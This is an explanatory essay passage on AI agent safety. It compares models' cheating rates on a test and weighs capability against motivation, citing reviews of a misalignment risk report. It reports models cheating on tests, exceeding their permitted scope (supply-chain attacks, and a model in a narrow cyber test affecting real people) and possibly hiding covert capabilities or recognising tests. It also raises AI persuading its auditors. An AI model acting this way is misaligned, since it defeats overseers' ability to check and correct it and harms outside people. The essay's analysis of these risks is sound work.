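| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the difference comes from the models. A supervisor would have to catch about 98.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring the uncorrected rate down to that of an unsupervised GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers who supervised Claude Code caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The choice of model could matter more to a company trying to reduce cheating than whether somebody approves each step.

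The ranking may be more reliable than the exact cheating rates. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually detect cheating by reading the work or asking another model to judge it, and both methods are error-prone. A model's rate also isn't fixed, as the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments showed.

Driving has a mild version of the same pattern. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's in the same city, at the same level of automation.

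### Capability and motivation

Capability and motivation also help explain such differences. Capability is what a system could do if it tried. Motivation is what it tends to pursue, whether or not anyone intended that. The word needn't imply that the system has feelings. Aguirre's three properties include capability, which he calls intelligence, but not motivation.

Greater capability mostly makes a car safer, because a car that predicts pedestrians' movements better hits fewer of them. A more capable general-purpose agent also makes fewer accidental mistakes, but if it pursues something its users don't want, it can do more damage and is harder to catch and correct.

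In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing the wrong aims was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

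Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger, and that the models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

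A safety argument based on limited capability has to be made again for every new model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that by December these two newer OpenAI models had broken into the hardest test network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted weakness.

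More capable models don't always behave worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so they don't prove that OpenAI solved the problem, but they suggest that developers can influence a model's motivation separately from its skill.

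In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg contrasts Waymo, which became reliable in a small area before it expanded, with language-model agents, which companies release with broad abilities and much less reliability. Skorburg argues that the agents' unreliability protects people from an AI takeover for now, but that this protection won't last. If so, a company that made its agents more reliable would reduce everyday errors but also weaken that protection.

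### Would a narrow but highly capable agent be safe?

Defenders of narrow scope can cite chess programs, which play far better than any person and endanger nobody, as proof that great capability is harmless when it covers only one field. By their argument, a superhuman system for designing bridges could not deceive its operators, because it would have been trained only on bridges.

A 2026 test illustrates the opposing view. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the single task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Although the task was narrow, the model could pursue it in many ways. An automated car can only reach its destination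 by driving, whereas an agent with broad skills may pursue its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid.

The defender can reply that Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model with a narrow assignment, so the case is weak evidence about systems that are built to be narrow. AISI had also deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. With an enforced boundary, the same behaviour might have stayed inside the simulation.

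Those are good replies, but accepting them means giving up part of the original claim. They make safety depend on the system lacking certain skills and on a boundary that holds, and assigning it to one task provides neither. In some fields, no narrow system would be safe. A system that did nothing except break into computers would be as narrow as a chess program, but it would have the skill it needed to get past its own boundary.

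### Would a broad system that only answers be safe?

A system that only answers questions can't delete a file by mistake, because it leaves every action to a person, who can check the answer, ask someone else or do nothing. This is part of the appeal of Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI". The persuasion experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because most of the effect disappeared within months and the AI had no advantage when it worked at human speed.

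Critics can answer that the person is a weaker safeguard than this implies. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Participants in their experiments couldn't tell false claims from true ones, and an auditor may have the same difficulty. Persuasion that lasts only a minute could be enough to get someone to approve a payment. Some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are also dangerous even when the reader is fully in control.

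Whether a system that only answers questions stays safe depends on what people do with its answers. A doctor who treats a suggested diagnosis as one opinion can still correct it, but a clerk who accepts 97 out of 100 suggestions without reading them has given the system most of the autonomy its designers withheld, even though it still only produces text. A developer can also connect the same model to email and a bank account without retraining it, which lets it act as well as answer.
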